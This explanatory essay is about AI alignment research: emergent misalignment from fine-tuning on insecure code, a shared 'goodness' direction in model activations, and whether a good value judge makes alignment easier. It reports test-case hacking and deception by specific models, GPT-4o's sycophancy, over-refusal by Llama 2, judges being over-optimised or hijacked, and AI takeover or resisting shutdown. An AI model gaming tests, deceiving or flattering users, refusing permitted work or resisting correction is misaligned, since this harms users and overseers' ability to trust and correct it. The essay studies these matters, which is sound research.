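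In each training example, a user asked for simple code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, 6,000 different examples had strong effects and 500 had little effect. The trained model gave bad answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance.

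In the controls, training on secure code caused essentially no misconduct, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause misconduct, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in a talk on *Emergent Misalignment* that the model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them.

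To test whether the fine-tuning merely reversed the good behavior OpenAI had taught the model, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. When the prompt's format implied that an assistant was answering, the model trained on insecure code gave bad answers 58% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the one trained on secure code. When the format implied that an ordinary second user was answering, the figures were 5.6% and 1.6%. The base model must already have learned to associate bad code with bad conduct from text.

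Other researchers have found the effect less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently across repeated training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. The effect also depends on the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues used subtly harmful advice, for example about medicine, and produced broad misconduct in every model they tested, none larger than 32 billion parameters.

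### A direction for goodness

Soligo and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers subtracted the average activations for good answers from the average for bad ones. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the result was a list of 5,120 numbers, which defines a direction. Adding it to a normal model's activations made the model misbehave, and removing it from a misaligned model's activations mostly restored good behavior.

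Models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports had all moved in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between the directions was above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.01 or 0.02 of zero. The direction from one model could also repair models trained on different data.

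A model could fit examples of bad medical advice by becoming bad at medical advice and nothing else. Soligo and colleagues could produce such a model only by directly penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. Becoming generally bad fitted the training examples better for a given amount of change to the model. Many concepts fit the examples, and the network's inductive bias led it to learn one that people would also recognise.

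In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, Yudkowsky called the discovery of emergent misalignment "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it to suggest that good things, even ones as technical as secure code, were getting tangled together into one central preference. He thought people might then get more use out of AI before it became dangerous, though he didn't think the final outcome would change. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) adds some further evidence that good traits are linked, reporting that directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and willingness to accept correction tend to point the same way, though more clearly in some models than in others.

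Goodness can be complex even though one direction in a model seems to capture it, because computing a score along that direction is only the last step of a much larger computation. That step multiplies each of the 5,120 activations by a fixed number and adds up the products. The activations come from a computation with up to 14 billion parameters, which has to work out from the text who is doing what to whom. Because the score depends on all of that, the boundary it draws between good and bad answers can be extremely irregular. A person's feeling that an outcome is bad could likewise be the simple result of a complex computation.

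The direction may also be less unified than it looks. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad answers sometimes differed greatly in which kinds they gave. This is evidence against a single switch between good and evil, although a shared direction could still account for part of each change.

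Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were later more sceptical. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the book's website, they call the result slightly encouraging but doubt that a superintelligence would do anything good if it pushed the world as far as possible along this direction. Many things usually accompany goodness but not always, so the direction might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. As evidence that AI makes poor trade-offs, they cite Llama 2, an older model from Meta, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish.

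The fish is weak evidence, since it shows a fault in one old model's behaviour and nobody measured the direction in that model. Soligo and colleagues' results are more worrying, because they describe their misaligned models' behaviour as stereotypically evil, with crude sexism and speeches about the superiority of AI. If the bad end of the direction is a stereotype, the good end could be one too, perhaps of what a polite assistant would say. Researchers could check by searching for the outcomes that score highest along the direction and asking people whether they would want any of them.

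## Whether a machine that judges well is easier to align

If a machine can judge outcomes about as well as people can, perhaps nobody has to write out a long description of what is good. Builders could instead give an AI the short goal of bringing about whatever that judge rates highly. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was already close to such a judge. He thought Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should therefore expect alignment to be easier than it had previously thought.

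### From a long description to a short pointer

Barnett started from MIRI's own reason for expecting alignment to be difficult, which Arbital put as "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". He took this to be about the value identification problem, the problem of giving an AI a usable function that takes in an outcome and returns a number for how good it is. An AI that merely understood what people value would not solve this, because it might lie or stay silent when asked.

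In Barnett's view, GPT-4 came close to providing the function. Anyone could describe an outcome to it in English and get a verdict about as sensible as an ordinary person's. It also generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. If a model like this already contains a good description of human values, a program can refer to that description in a line or two of code. The AI's goal would then only need to be the output of one function, which is much simpler to specify than everything people value.

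Barnett argued that MIRI had described two hard problems, writing down the right goal and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was solved. Many readers thought he was accusing MIRI of having expected AI to misunderstand human values, though he denied this in the post and again in the comments.

Some of Barnett's best evidence came from a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse gets a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that the example was never about whether an AI understands the word "fill". He wrote that even for a small task, it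 is hard to find a ranking of possible worlds that an AI could maximise without doing serious harm. But that is nearly the same problem that Barnett said had become easier.

Bensinger also doubted that MIRI had ever considered a readable value function an important part of alignment. Barnett pointed to another Arbital page, according to which a function from a physical description of the universe to its true value would probably solve the whole problem. The page supports his account of MIRI's past views, but it gives less support to his argument about GPT-4, which judges short English descriptions about as well as an average person and is far from the function on that page.

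### The forecast

Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. He expected them to tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people do, and said he might bet on it.

He has done well on judgement. Frontier models now agree with the majority on ordinary moral cases about as often as people agree with one another. They can also follow the spirit of a request. In one recent example, a hypothetical child asks where to find the farm their dog went to, and the model works out that it should refer the child to their parents.

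Models' conduct has been more mixed. *Alignment is not solved*, which is optimistic overall, reports that OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, that its o3 often lied, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to hacking test cases, or getting code to pass its tests without doing the job properly. These were early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Hacking a test is a small version of flooding the room, but it is unlikely to come from ignorance, because a model that can write the code can presumably also say that its user wanted the code to work.

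Some researchers have still become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. Getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because they would help but were never the main problem.

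Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in his May 2024 note on the wishes essay. He complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as a prediction that superintelligences would fail to understand human values, and pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI.

Some readers do make the mistake the note corrects, but Barnett didn't. Complexity was supposed to make it hard to get an AI to want the right things, and Barnett argued that an AI built to want the output of a function doesn't have to want anything complicated. Yudkowsky answered that a perfect judge might simplify some approaches to alignment, but that they would still fail because nobody knows how to give an AI any chosen goal. If that is right, a simple goal would face the same obstacle.

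Bensinger argued that preferences are likely to be harder to instil than beliefs, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. A machine that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about economics as well, so training it to be competent tends to correct the fault. The same training is less likely to make a machine care about people, because one that doesn't care can be just as good at astrophysics as one that does.

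The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers decide what training punishes, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as it penalizes false beliefs. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, but which believes that doing what its programmers want will help. It would do as well in training as an AI with the intended goal, so training could not eliminate it.

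Such an AI is possible, but it has to acquire the odd goal first, and we can't infer from the complexity of value how often training produces one. Other commenters questioned whether anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences, since a chatbot acts by producing text and the same computation both predicts and acts. One of them, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to grant that current models do care about people's preferences. He asked whether more powerful models would still care when they optimised much harder, and whether they would care about other things too. These questions seem more useful than whether GPT-4 "really" cares, because researchers can at least begin to test them.

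### What a short instruction is worth

One commenter argued that Barnett's pointer was no great advance, since "Dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction. Nobody thinks a telephone makes alignment much easier, the commenter said, even if the person who answers is a moral philosopher. Others called this a bad analogy because the person on the phone is slow, knows little about the decision and is less intelligent than the AI that is calling, while a language model could be part of the AI and follow its reasoning at every step.

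Those advantages are enough to reject the complaint that the judge would be useless. But a better judge doesn't guarantee that the AI will act on its advice.

The pointer may also be longer than it looks. In an exchange under *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a post about two papers on the limits of alignment, one participant argued that a pointer is only an index into a vast number of possibilities, which pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, must already have narrowed down. The other agreed, but estimated that 30 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) amount to about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store. Some bits are therefore much easier to obtain than others. This favours Barnett, because if developers get a good description of human values as a by-product of training they would do anyway, its length matters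 little to them.

### An argument in premises

In the comments on the wishes essay, one of Barnett's critics set out a different way for complexity to make alignment difficult. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- A1. If you try to specify what you want by hand, you fail.
- A2. Therefore, what you want is algorithmically complex.
- B1. An AI will get its values from some process, which makes some values more likely than others.
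- B2. We want to influence that process so that the AI ends up with our values.
- B3. We don't know how to steer it towards anything specific.
- B4. Without such steering, the process probably favours simple values, so any particular complex set is unlikely.
- C1. From A2 and B4, an AI is unlikely to have our values unless we intervene skilfully.
- C2. From B3 and C1, an AI is unlikely to have our values.

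The argument doesn't assume that complex values are hard to refer to, so Barnett cannot refute it just by giving a short way to refer to them.

Another commenter objected that the conclusion would follow even if human values were quite simple. If a goal takes N bits to write down, only one of the 2^N strings of that length is the right one. Suppose human values took just 100 bits, about as much as a dozen letters of ordinary computer text. A process that chose a 100-bit string at random would have about one chance in 10^30 of finding them. A billion bits would make the odds far worse, but they are already hopeless at 100. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on B3, the premise that nobody can steer.

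The objector noticed that complexity would matter again if people had partial control over an AI's goal. If builders could fix 1,000 bits of the goal and chance settled the rest, they could reliably give the AI a 900-bit goal but not a million-bit one. A pointer would then help a great deal, because it might reduce the million-bit goal to a few hundred bits. So either the argument works without complexity, or it depends on complexity and a good judge would weaken it.

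This assumes that the process that forms an AI's goals can use the pointer. Another comment in the thread imagines a scientist who wants to grow meat in vats and needs cells with about 500 particular gene variants. A colleague produces a program that scores any genome for suitability. The target now has a short name, but the scientist still can't get the 500 variants into a cell. A critic replied that the comparison holds only if nobody has any idea how to use what a model has learned to direct its behaviour, and that several plausible plans now exist. AI developers are better placed than the scientist because reinforcement learning can use a score directly, changing the model a little at a time in whatever way raises the score.

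### When the judge becomes the target

Yudkowsky objects to relying on such a score, arguing that a function can't be attached to an AI directly because something physical has to compute it. Suppose a person presses a button to show approval. An AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can get approval by drugging the person or by building a robot to seize the button.

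Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors would stay in control. He wrote that evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it, and that people can use tools without goals of their own to help evaluate and monitor an AI. A sudoku, for example, takes far longer to solve than to check. It is less clear that advice is easier to evaluate than to give, because bad advice can be very pleasing to the person judging it.

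In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

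Training found answers that people rated highly but that weren't good for them, without anything like an AI seizing a button. Barnett could fairly reply that a thumbs-up is a much cruder measure than a language model's judgment, and that GPT-4o itself might have rated the flattery as bad if somebody had asked it to. People also caught the fault within days, but only after the release, and evaluation was supposed to catch it before then.

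More sophisticated judges have the same weakness. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The scores the imitations gave kept rising, while those from the original judge rose at first and then fell.

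When the researchers optimised by sampling many answers and keeping the one the imitation scored highest, the original judge's score closely followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the imitation. According to the formula, the score peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger imitations did better. In 2025, Lorenz Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation tended to shrink when they retrained the judge over successive rounds, although the gains from each round shrank too.

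Soares expects the problem to be severe for a superintelligence. He thinks small flaws in a language model's picture of how people reflect on their values would compound into big differences in what the AI finally aims for. He would rather point the AI at a careful human, or at humanity as a whole, than at a model's idea of a careful human. But he also wrote that learning values isn't very hard if indirect methods like this are allowed, and that most of the difficulty lies in pointing an AI at anything at all. He and Barnett hardly disagree about how useful a long list of values is.

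### How close is close enough

A flawed judge is much less worrying if an AI can be somewhat wrong about value without causing a disaster. *But exactly how complex and fragile* questions the traditional argument that value is so fragile that such errors would be disastrous.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of that argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website. They again use the example of a future with every human value except novelty. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely stop the AI from acting until they had finished. The example is meant to show that having most human values is different from having all of them with a low weight. An AI with something like a conservationist's instincts might preserve humanity but edit people to suit its other preferences, much as humans might edit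 agonising parasites out of nature. An AI that cared a little about free people getting what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die.

In a footnote, they accept that nobody would have to list every human preference and its weight. An AI could in theory have the goal of doing what people mean, and giving it all of human value would be no harder than giving it that goal. They still consider this a pipe dream for AI built by current methods. But they say it would avoid the problem of the sheer number of human preferences, which is the difficulty that complexity of value was about.

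The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2025 shortly before he joined Anthropic, accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong values are ruinous in an AI that optimises the long-term future extremely hard, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. Even with perfect values, he argues, it would probably take over the world, since it could do more good that way. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resist shutdown.

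The match may not need to be exact for that purpose. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the concepts differ in a case where lying would help it seize power. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, yet they recognise most new photographs of cats. Searching for the most catlike image is a harder test, as it was with faces, but Carlsmith thinks refusing to go rogue is more like recognising cats. He knows of arguments that value is fragile, but of no comparable argument that willingness to accept correction is fragile.

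The comparison with classifying cat photographs leaves out the effect of searching for the best plan. An AI told to make as much money as possible over ten years will search through many plans, and the most profitable may be those that its rule against lying wrongly allows. Carlsmith discusses this problem and considers it one of the two biggest for his approach, along with giving such rules the right weight. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which have fewer ways to take over, and wants their help in finding a safer approach. Relying on alien motives to restrain machines smarter than people seems extremely dangerous to him.

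His argument moves the difficulty from describing good outcomes to making good behaviour hold up in new situations. A 2026 essay that describes alignment as tractable but not solved similarly divides the problem into choosing values, loading them into a model, making sure nothing erases or overrides them, and making sure they give acceptable results across many situations and over long periods. Most of the progress it describes is in loading values. People preferred answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with human feedback, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Anthropic later trained models to be harmless using a short list of principles in plain English, with no human labels for harmful answers.

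The essay is less optimistic about making values last. People can still use deliberately chosen prompts, known as jailbreaks, to make models abandon their values, and models sometimes misbehave without such prompts. Language models are also the easiest case, because they lack effective long-term memory and their values need to hold only until the conversation resets. Another writer concludes from jailbreaks that models never internalised the values, so even loading values remains unsolved. That standard seems too strict, since people also act against their values under pressure and we don't conclude that they had none. Jailbreaks are still a serious problem for Barnett's proposal, because if a prompt can make the judge call a terrible outcome good, an AI rewarded for the judge's approval has an incentive to find that prompt.
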